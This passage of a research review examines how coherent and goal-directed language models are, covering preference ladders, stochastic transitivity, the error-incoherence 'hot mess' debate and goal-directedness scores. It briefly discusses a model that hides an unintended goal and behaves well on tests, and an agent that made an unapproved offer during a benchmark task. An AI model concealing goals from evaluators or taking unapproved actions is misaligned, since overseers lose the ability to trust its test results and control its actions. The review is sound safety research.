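| Model | Strict pass, reasoning off | Strict pass, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
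| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5, post-trained | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

Reasoning added 33 points for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 20 for the middle one and 17 for the largest. It helped much less in Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Larger models did not consistently do better. The middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed slightly more curves than the largest GPT-5.4 model did with reasoning on. This counts against the idea that larger models are more coherent, though distillation makes it hard to say what size alone contributes.

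Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of curves about life and species and 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That is reasonable, but the evidence is limited because only four of the 100 ladders are about life and species, three are about personal freedom and one is about religion.

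### How noise affects the strict test

A coherent chooser that cares very little about the ladder's property can have a true win rate of 50% at every step, with answers that vary at random. With 20 independent trials per step, its curve would have no dips, and so pass, only about once in 500 attempts. A chooser with a true win rate of 99% at every step would pass about 31% of the time, and one at exactly 100% would always pass, because ties between steps count as passes. All three are equally coherent, and their scores differ only because some choosers' answers vary more than others'.

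The strict score therefore depends heavily on decisiveness. Opus 4.6 has nearly flat average curves and the lowest trend figures in the table, yet it has the highest strict score when reasoning is on. A model that always picks the comparison statement, however good the ladder statement becomes, passes without showing any sensitivity to the ladder. Decisiveness may also explain part of the gain from reasoning. In all six models that ran in both modes, reasoning lowered the share of curves with a trend, which would happen if it pushed more win rates to 0 or 100% and held them there.

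Noise probably explains less of the 40% failure rate than the coin-flipping example suggests. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer, so repeated trials should mostly agree. They also report that win rates tended to be near 0 or 1. Dips at that setting are more likely to come from wording. For example, the middle step of the happiness ladder is a plain seven-word sentence with a ten-minute time limit at the end, while its neighbours are long and descriptive, and a model might react to that difference. In one check of the ladders, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Of the 146 ladders, nine passed at every step, 22 clearly failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders that passed the remaining checks.

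Ajayi and colleagues define a noise check that resimulates each curve from its observed win rates and counts how often the simulated curve rises without a dip, but they report no results from it. The check would also mislabel as incoherent a chooser whose win rate is 50% at every point, because its simulated curves would almost always contain dips. Counting only dips too large to be explained by chance would work better.

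One trend measure, an R-squared value, shows how closely the best steadily rising or steadily falling curve fits the seven points, where 1 is a perfect fit. It averaged 0.932, while pure noise would average about 0.5 at most. It ignores direction, so a model whose preference for the ladder statement fell at each step would also score well. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks direction, and it found a rising trend in 77.2% of curves, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Near-identical repeated answers make that result look more certain than it should. In the other 22.8% of curves, the model may have been indifferent to the property, or the win rate may have had no room to rise.

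In these results, the models' choices mostly move in the right direction but contain local reversals. Since 77.2% of curves have a rising trend and 40.5% have a dip, at least 17.7% must have both. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, the figure is at least 60.8%. A dip isn't necessarily a preference cycle, which appears only when the win rate crosses 50%. If the win rate falls from 95% to 90%, the model still prefers the ladder statement both times.

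This changes the comparison between the GLM-4.5 base model and its post-trained version. The base model scores far higher on strict monotonicity but only slightly higher on the trend measures, with an R-squared of 0.964 against 0.957 and a rising trend in 87.4% of curves against 79.1%. Its score comes from output probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, while the post-trained model's comes from 20 answers, which often tie when the model is decisive. Ajayi and colleagues interpret the gap as support for the view that a base model holds many possible characters, from which post-training selects one. The gap is weak evidence for that view until someone scores both models the same way.

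### One ranking or several

Other researchers define coherence in ways that allow for some inconsistent choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards for whether a model's choices fit a single transitive ranking. The weaker standard requires the model to choose in line with the ranking at least half the time for every pair, and the stronger requires at least 90%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to investment choices. A model can sometimes pick a plainly worse portfolio and still satisfy the axiom, as long as it is more likely to pick the better one.

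Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain models' inconsistent choices. Such noise should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that a chooser who tends to pick $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ picks $i$ over $k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The violations were too large for noise around a single ranking to explain, even when the researchers held the prompt wording and the order of options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

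The test assumes that every item is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the noise differ between items. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The second beats the third 92% of the time, but the first beats the third only 74% of the time because its utility varies much more. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the mean utilities give a single ranking. True cycles like the one with the athlete are impossible whether or not the noise is equal, so they are better evidence of inconsistency.

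Chawla and colleagues instead use a mixture of several rankings, and their results suggest that the number of rankings needed depends on the subject as much as on the model. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but its choices about jokes required about three. Some models also required several for city populations, where the right answer is a matter of fact. Several rankings therefore need not mean several sets of values, since a model may use different shortcuts for different cities.

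### Wording, order and the chance to abstain

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. Changes of context can have much larger effects. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium and an ordinary product after a cue suggesting either pleasure or practicality. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium one after a pleasure cue. Describing the purchase as a special treat raised the rate by 248% compared with calling it a normal purchase, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%.

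A treat may be a good reason to spend more, so the first of these effects isn't clearly incoherent. The gift card effect is harder to defend, since the money buys the same things. GPT-4o's answers also depend on how directly someone asks. Its pairwise choices imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that models deny such rankings when asked directly.

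The order of the options also affects the model's choices, which bears on the axioms. GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first when choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was raised to 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when the sum was lowered to 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split, which greatly improved the fit of the utilities.

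The example fits a preferential gap as well as it fits indifference. Only a slightly larger sum, such as 3,100 dollars, could distinguish them, and the sums in the example are much further from 3,000. A forced choice doesn't let the model decline to rank two things, so the standard method records a gap as indifference and can make incomplete preferences look complete.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models endorse with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. Letting models answer neutrally or abstain when stating their values removed weak signals, and the stated ranking then matched their forced choices much better. But when models could also abstain in the scenarios, they often did, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to around zero or below, so much of the apparent agreement depended on forcing the models to choose.

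### From choices to actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their decisions show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles a model endorses with its decisions in detailed scenarios. For a forecaster, those decisions fall between stated and revealed preferences, because the model's output only describes what it would do.

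Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences carried over to some extent to open questions, though the answers had no consequences for the models. On questions such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The rate rose with capability (a correlation of 0.87).

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a preferred outcome would make a model work harder. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains (countries, religions, animal species and policies). The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, as good a fit as any in earlier work. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the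 entry won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promise.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. A direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect it. The models also took some account of the promised outcome, since harmful causes lowered the win rate to 40.5% against a prompt with no sponsor.

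The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and an agent has no reason to work for a reward it thinks is fictional. Their reaction to harmful causes suggests some belief but does not settle the question, since developers train models to avoid contributing to harm even in fiction. However, the questions used to measure their preferences also described equally fictional outcomes. Whether or not the models believed in the sponsor, a utility function that predicts nearly every answer in one format predicted nothing about effort in another, as one would expect if consistency develops within a type of task before it extends across contexts.

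Models can still show clear preferences when their choices have real consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models from ten providers chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they chose. They showed clear preferences for some tasks, such as explaining concepts and troubleshooting. These preferences were similar across all the models, which suggests a common source such as overlapping training data or the shared role of assistant. Mazeika and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their finding that fitted utilities become more alike as models become more capable.

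Games allow a more exact comparison. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to a model's answers to questions to predict outcomes in the final round of several games. No later move could affect the choice in that round, so a mismatch between the prediction and the outcome can't come from poor planning. The most consistent mismatch concerned the model's own monetary payoff, while the effects on partners and the environment varied with the game and the model. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work in which preferences predicted a model's advice about donations and its refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So far, elicited preferences seem to predict further judgements better than they predict effort or self-interested play.

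### Training a model to be consistent

If developers wanted higher coherence scores, they could train for them. For any three options, let $p_{ab}$ be the probability that the model picks $a$ over $b$. The probability that its three answers form a cycle is

$$p_{ab}\,p_{bc}\,p_{ca} + p_{ba}\,p_{cb}\,p_{ac}$$

which is 0.25 for a model that answers at random and 0 for one that never answers in a cycle. Developers could add this quantity to the training loss, averaged over many sets of three. A model that reached the minimum would have transitive choices by construction. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) supplies the link to utility: it proves that a single numerical reward can represent a set of preferences exactly when they are transitive.

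The penalty doesn't depend on which ranking the model adopts. A model that always picked the option whose text comes first alphabetically would score a perfect 0, even though its choices would ignore what the options describe. It would also fail the requirement that a utility function rank outcomes named in advance, such as money or lives. The penalty covers only choices between outcomes that are certain to occur, so a model can score 0 without treating lotteries as an expected-utility maximizer would.

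Existing methods enforce narrower kinds of consistency. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to answer an altered prompt, such as one with flattery or a trick added, as it answers the clean version. Because the model's own answers are the targets, developers don't need old answers from other models. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared four such methods on five models and found that they preserved performance on tests of arithmetic, common sense and factual accuracy. This kind of training therefore sacrifices little capability, at least at the scale of those experiments. *Position* (2026) calls for developers to optimize models for self-consistency across any relation that should hold between answers, including the relation between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that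 their ladders could also supply a training reward.

In the closest experiment to training on preferences themselves, Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly with a larger model and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices on 10,196 questions. Agreement with the assembly on 2,550 new forced-choice questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, however, the share of answers that named the model's highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They describe this behavior as mostly preserved, which is fair for a small drop, but the training did not make the model act on its utilities more often.

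Success on such questions need not carry over to other tasks, because training changes a network only as far as needed to lower the loss. A loss computed on answers of "A" or "B" is equally low whether or not the network uses the same ranking when it writes code. The new test questions in the assembly experiment had the same format as the training questions, so they could not show whether the network used the ranking in other tasks. Prompting doesn't reliably solve this problem either. When Mahajan and colleagues put models' stated preferences into the models' instructions, their choices in risky scenarios still did not reliably match those preferences.

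A developer who wanted an agent to act coherently would have to score its trade-offs across whole tasks, for example by checking whether it weighs safety against speed the same way in two unrelated projects.

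## Consistency of a model's errors across repeated attempts

Another way to look for coherence is to give a model the same task many times and compare its failures. The failures should be much the same each time if the model is competently pursuing the wrong goal, and should vary if it has no steady aim.

The idea goes back to an informal survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Volunteers with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning listed 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six others by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour. The raters judged smarter entities less coherent among living creatures, organizations and AI models. But the six disagreed widely about coherence, and people may call an intelligent creature incoherent because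 they can't follow its plans. Sohl-Dickstein treated the result as a pilot, and suggested it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. A footnote restated the idea in terms of bias and variance, which researchers can measure.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 1, and a model gives the answers 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 in four attempts. Its average answer is 0.7, which is 0.3 too low. The square of that gap, 0.09, is the squared bias. Each answer is also 0.1 away from the model's own average, and the mean square of those distances, 0.01, is the variance. Together they make up the mean squared error, 0.10. In general, if $y$ is the correct answer, $f$ is one attempt and $\bar f$ is the average attempt,

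$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-y)^2\right] = (\bar f - y)^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[(f-\bar f)^2\right]$$

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

The model in the example scores 0.1. A second model, with a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.009, scores 0.9 because most of its error is variance. Yet its total error is a tenth as large as the first model's, and its variance is slightly smaller.

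Multiple-choice answers are letters, which have no average. Hägele and colleagues therefore treat each answer as a set of probabilities over the options, and measure distances between these sets with logarithms instead of squares. (A squared version gave similar results.) On coding tasks the squared version works directly, because each automatic test either passes, which counts as 1, or fails, which counts as 0. If a test passes in a fraction $p$ of runs, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the total error is $1-p$. Dividing the variance by the error gives

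$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. If a model improves from passing 20% of the time to 80%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. This makes it risky to compare error-incoherence between models of different ability.

### Long and short attempts

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all leading reasoning models in summer 2025. The tasks came from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (real software bugs that an agent has to fix) and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On MMLU and GPQA, they used ten sets of example questions in the prompt and made three attempts with each, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

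On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions. This could reflect difficulty, since models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. On GPQA, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. Because error-incoherence is the share of total error due to variance, and total error was about the same, the longer half must have had more variance. Splitting SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

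*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but offers a different explanation. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can reach almost any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of which model answered it. A model may also reason for longer on the attempts where it happens to be uncertain.

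Results on reasoning budgets suggest that the length of reasoning isn't itself the cause. A reasoning budget is a setting that controls how long a model may reason before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think extra reasoning may help a model notice and correct its mistakes, but developers don't publish how the budgets work. Qwen3's reasoning is open to inspection, so they counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in it, as a rough sign of self-correction. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU the two rose together.

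A more reliable way to reduce error-incoherence is to average several attempts, which is called ensembling. If the attempts are independent, averaging $E$ of them divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, in ensembles of up to 32. In the earlier example, averaging nine attempts would cut the accurate model's variance from 0.009 to 0.001, and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent that sends payments or deletes files usually can't average attempts, because it can't start over.

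### Larger and smaller models

Model size had a less consistent effect on error-incoherence than reasoning length did, and was a weaker predictor of it. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but rose noisily on the hardest. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Gemma 3 showed much the same pattern, while Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions.

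The clearest rise with network size comes from the networks that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer worked on a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function that curves 50 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 of the optimizer's paths, each 4,096 steps long, to predict the next step from the current position. Each network then ran on its own for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. The networks always gave their most probable output, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from random sampling.

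Larger networks followed the correct path for longer, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Smaller networks left the correct path and got stuck, which kept their variance low. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the small networks were biased because they lacked skill, and that nothing suggests they were aiming at something else. That seems right, because every network learned from the same optimizer, and a network that gets stuck halfway is biased without having a different goal. The experiment shows that imitating single steps can leave a lot of variance over a long run, but not how quickly a wrong goal would disappear.

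### When a steadier model scores higher

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the data behind the size comparison. It found that when answers are single letters, a question's error-incoherence is approximately the share of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer divided by the share that differ from the correct answer. If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the score is about 1, however rarely the model answers incorrectly.

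They illustrated this by scoring invented answers with the original study's code. Each row below gives nine attempts at a question with three options.

| Invented model | Error-incoherence | Split of answers (correct, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 1.000 | 8, 1, 0 |
| Right slightly more often than not | 0.997 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Spreads its answers evenly | 0.940 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Usually wrong in the same way | 0.125 | 1, 8, 0 |

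The models in the first and last rows are equally consistent, since each gives its most common answer eight times out of nine. Of the two, the one that is usually right gets the highest score in the table, higher even than the model that spreads its answers evenly.

The same thing happens across a whole test. A hypothetical weak model makes ten attempts at each of 100 questions. It gets 50 questions wrong every time, always with the same answer, and gets the other 50 right eight times out of ten. It gives 600 wrong answers and departs from its usual answer 100 times, so its error-incoherence is 100/600, or about 0.17. A stronger model gets only 10 questions wrong every time and the other 90 right nine times out of ten. It gives 190 wrong answers and departs from its usual answer 90 times, so its error-incoherence is 90/190, or about 0.47. The stronger model's error-incoherence is nearly three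 times as high, even though it changes its answer less often.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original answers, including how often two attempts at the same question differ and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. These measures also have a weakness, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, since larger models can vary less overall while variation makes up more of their remaining error on hard questions. For someone tracking coherence, the fall in variation is more relevant than the change in its share of the error.

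A similar pattern appears within single answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the next-word probabilities of Qwen3 models with those of a larger model in the same family. The spread of the disagreement across possible words made up 31% of the squared disagreement for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Both the spread and the average disagreement shrank with size, but the spread shrank more slowly.

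Chakrabarti also reports that the rate of false claims rises faster over the course of an answer in larger models. On one test of long factual answers, the rate of unsupported claims rose from 11% to about 28% for the largest Qwen3 model (a 153% increase) and from 63% to about 72% for the smallest (a 14% increase). The largest model was therefore still far more reliable at the end of its answers than the smallest.

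### The dispute over the conclusions

RobertM mainly objects that Hägele and colleagues switch between a technical measure and the everyday meaning of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have almost the highest possible error-incoherence, but it would hardly ever fail. RobertM sees no reason to think such a model could not pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. On this view, a superintelligence that dominated humanity could score as more incoherent than humans.

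A member of the research team replied that the measure is meant to separate the type of error from its frequency. Developers work hard to make errors rarer but do little to influence how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. The researcher also argued that the model in RobertM's example would be safer than one with the opposite mix, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies of the model and over time. This is a fair point about failures like those in the tests, but it is less reassuring about a model that hides its goal. Such a model would show bias when it acted on the goal, as the researcher noted, but on a test it was trying to pass, it might make only ordinary slips and score close to 1.

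RobertM also thinks that experiments on small models reveal almost nothing about superintelligence. The reply pointed out that trends in loss have often held from toy systems up to large models, and argued that measured trends are a better guide than thought experiments. But those loss trends were smooth and all went in the same direction. Error-incoherence rises with model size in some experiments and falls in others, so it is much harder to extrapolate.

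The team did change its wording. In a comment under RobertM's post, one member agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The conference abstract described models as becoming more incoherent when they reason for longer, whereas the revised abstract describes their failures that way. The team's blog post now uses "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues still predict that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, but they now call their results "a piece of evidence" for this.

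Capable systems could still be dangerous even if they turned out to be incoherent in the everyday sense. In the online discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter noted that its reassuring conclusion seems to need the extra premise that an agent can be harmed only by a more coherent one. Humans are a counterexample, because people have driven many simpler animals to extinction even though the survey's raters judged smarter creatures to be less coherent.

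### Contradictions and unreliable work

Variation between attempts isn't always a sign of incoherence. A question may have several reasonable readings, or the model may not care which answer it gives. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions with clear meanings and either high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single person could sincerely hold together. If a fraction $p_k$ of the answers falls into position $k$, the spread is

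$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. It equals 1 when all the answers agree, and 2 when they divide evenly between two positions.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions, and each kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the models are coherent, because the test detects only glaring contradictions and developers already train models to give certain answers to many of its questions.

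The results for fine-tuned models are more useful for studying training, because the models all start from GPT-4.1. When asked 20 times who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. That version also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so some of its confusion may reflect lost ability. But other fine-tuned versions became less consistent without any such loss. Consistency returned to normal when the researchers mixed ordinary examples into two of the narrow training sets, though they ran only a few such trials. The comparison still shows that further training can reduce a model's coherence.

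Current agents are much less consistent on realistic work than on short questions. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday office tasks with simulated coworkers. The best agent, Astra 6.2 max, attempted 94 of the tasks three times each. It solved 50% of them every time, 34% only some of the time and 16% never, so between 42% and 59% of its failed runs were on tasks it solved in another run. In half of the 32 tasks with mixed results, the agent did something in a failed run that the task required it not to do, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. These lapses look more like accidents than a settled policy, though three runs per task are too few to rule out a goal that the agent acts on only occasionally.

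### What scores of zero and one describe

An error-incoherence of zero means that every failure on a given question is identical. This could happen with a capable system that has a fixed wrong goal, a model with a firm but mistaken belief about chemistry, or a broken model that answers "C" to everything. RobertM raises the broken model as an objection, and the team accepts in its reply that such a model would count as perfectly coherent by this measure.

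A score of one means that the errors cancel out around the correct answer. A model that errs only once in a thousand attempts can score one, and a random guesser scores close to one on the letter-based version.

An expected-utility maximizer has no fixed place on this scale. If its goal is to answer correctly and it can, it makes no errors, and the score is zero divided by zero. If it has a different goal, it makes consistent errors where that goal favours a particular wrong answer, but its answers may vary where it is indifferent. The score is also calculated separately for each question, so it doesn't show whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other. A model that repeated the fruit trader's preference cycle in every attempt would have zero variance.

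## Goal-directedness and the persistence of goals

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains or predicts a system's behaviour. It differs from capability, because a capable system may not try. A strong but bored chess player can lose to a weaker one who concentrates. It also differs from preference coherence. The fruit trader paid for every swap it wanted, so each trade was goal-directed, but its preferences still formed a cycle. Forecasts of loss of control depend on a system that both tries hard and keeps pursuing the same goal.

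### Scoring behaviour against a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

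In the example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse can see the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps.

1. Posit a utility function. Here the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. Work out how a mouse with that utility function would act if it sometimes made mistakes. This is the softly optimal policy, which takes action $a$ with probability
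$$\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$
where $U(a)$ is the action's expected utility and $\beta$ sets how reliably the mouse picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always chooses the best action. Of all policies that earn the same expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill.
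3. Find the $\beta$ that best predicts the real mouse. With $\beta = \ln 2$, the two actions have weights of 2 and 0.5, so the policy goes toward the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 0.8.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the same figure for a uniform guess:
$$(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

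A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. Doubling every utility halves the best $\beta$ and leaves the score unchanged. Because $\beta$ can be negative, a mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would score 0.19, the same as one that went to it 80% of the time. If the goal is unknown, the observer chooses some variables, tries every utility function over them and reports the highest score.

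The maximum score is the logarithm of the number of available actions, summed over all the decisions. A system reaches it if its behaviour is the only optimal policy for the posited utility function, which doesn't require intelligence. Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on or off once a minute, and the utility function gives 1 for each minute in which the room moves toward 20 degrees. The thermostat always takes the only optimal action, so it gets the maximum, about 998 for a full day. A chess program that found the only best move out of 30 on each of 40 turns would also get the maximum, but its total would be only 136. The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for a goal, however simple that goal is.

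MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simple policies for crossing a small grid without falling off a cliff. When one move in ten was random, the score for the intended goal was 2.4, and it fell almost to zero as the moves became more random. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies could now do well. But when the method had to find a goal instead of being given one, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the intended one predicted its behaviour better.

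The score is also a poor measure of how far ahead a goal reaches. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its score for tomorrow must be at least as high as its score for next week. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, since observers don't have to wait long for evidence. It also limits forecasters, because a high score for tomorrow can't show whether the agent cares about anything later.

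The measure is difficult to apply to language models because it requires running many alternative policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation in a realistic one. The score also depends on which variables the utility function can use. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that some utility function over histories fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a definition that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy is nearly optimal for many reward functions that are zero in most situations, but it too was tested only in toy environments.

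### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested language models directly, by asking how fully they use their abilities toward a goal in the prompt. Their score is

$$\frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model's abilities would allow 17.5, and it builds 16.5, so it scores 0.6. A model that is worse at measuring blocks, and could manage only 16.5 at best, would score 1 for the same tower.

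To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers split each task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. For the tower, they asked it to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat without limit. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. In a second task, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, they had to build those towers while random actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them. A fourth task combined all these demands.

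The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores, but even they seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the tower task and the combined task, though the gap was within the margin of error. Several models scored 1 when the task was only to find a way to divide the blocks. The most common failure was measuring the blocks too few times. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on.

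Models' goal-directedness scores did not always match their capability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on the planning and building task, though no model did it perfectly. Long prompts don't explain most of the shortfall, since Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of its full ability.

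A low score may also mean that the model is strongly directed toward a goal that the test doesn't measure. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so effort seems to be partly a stable trait. This shows some consistency across contexts, but only in how hard a model works, whatever the goal. A system that scored 1 on every possible task would put all its ability into whatever the prompt asked for, and it would not need a fixed utility function of its own to do so.

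### Mistaken beliefs and weak pursuit

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. To separate this from a lack of effort, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, saw a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

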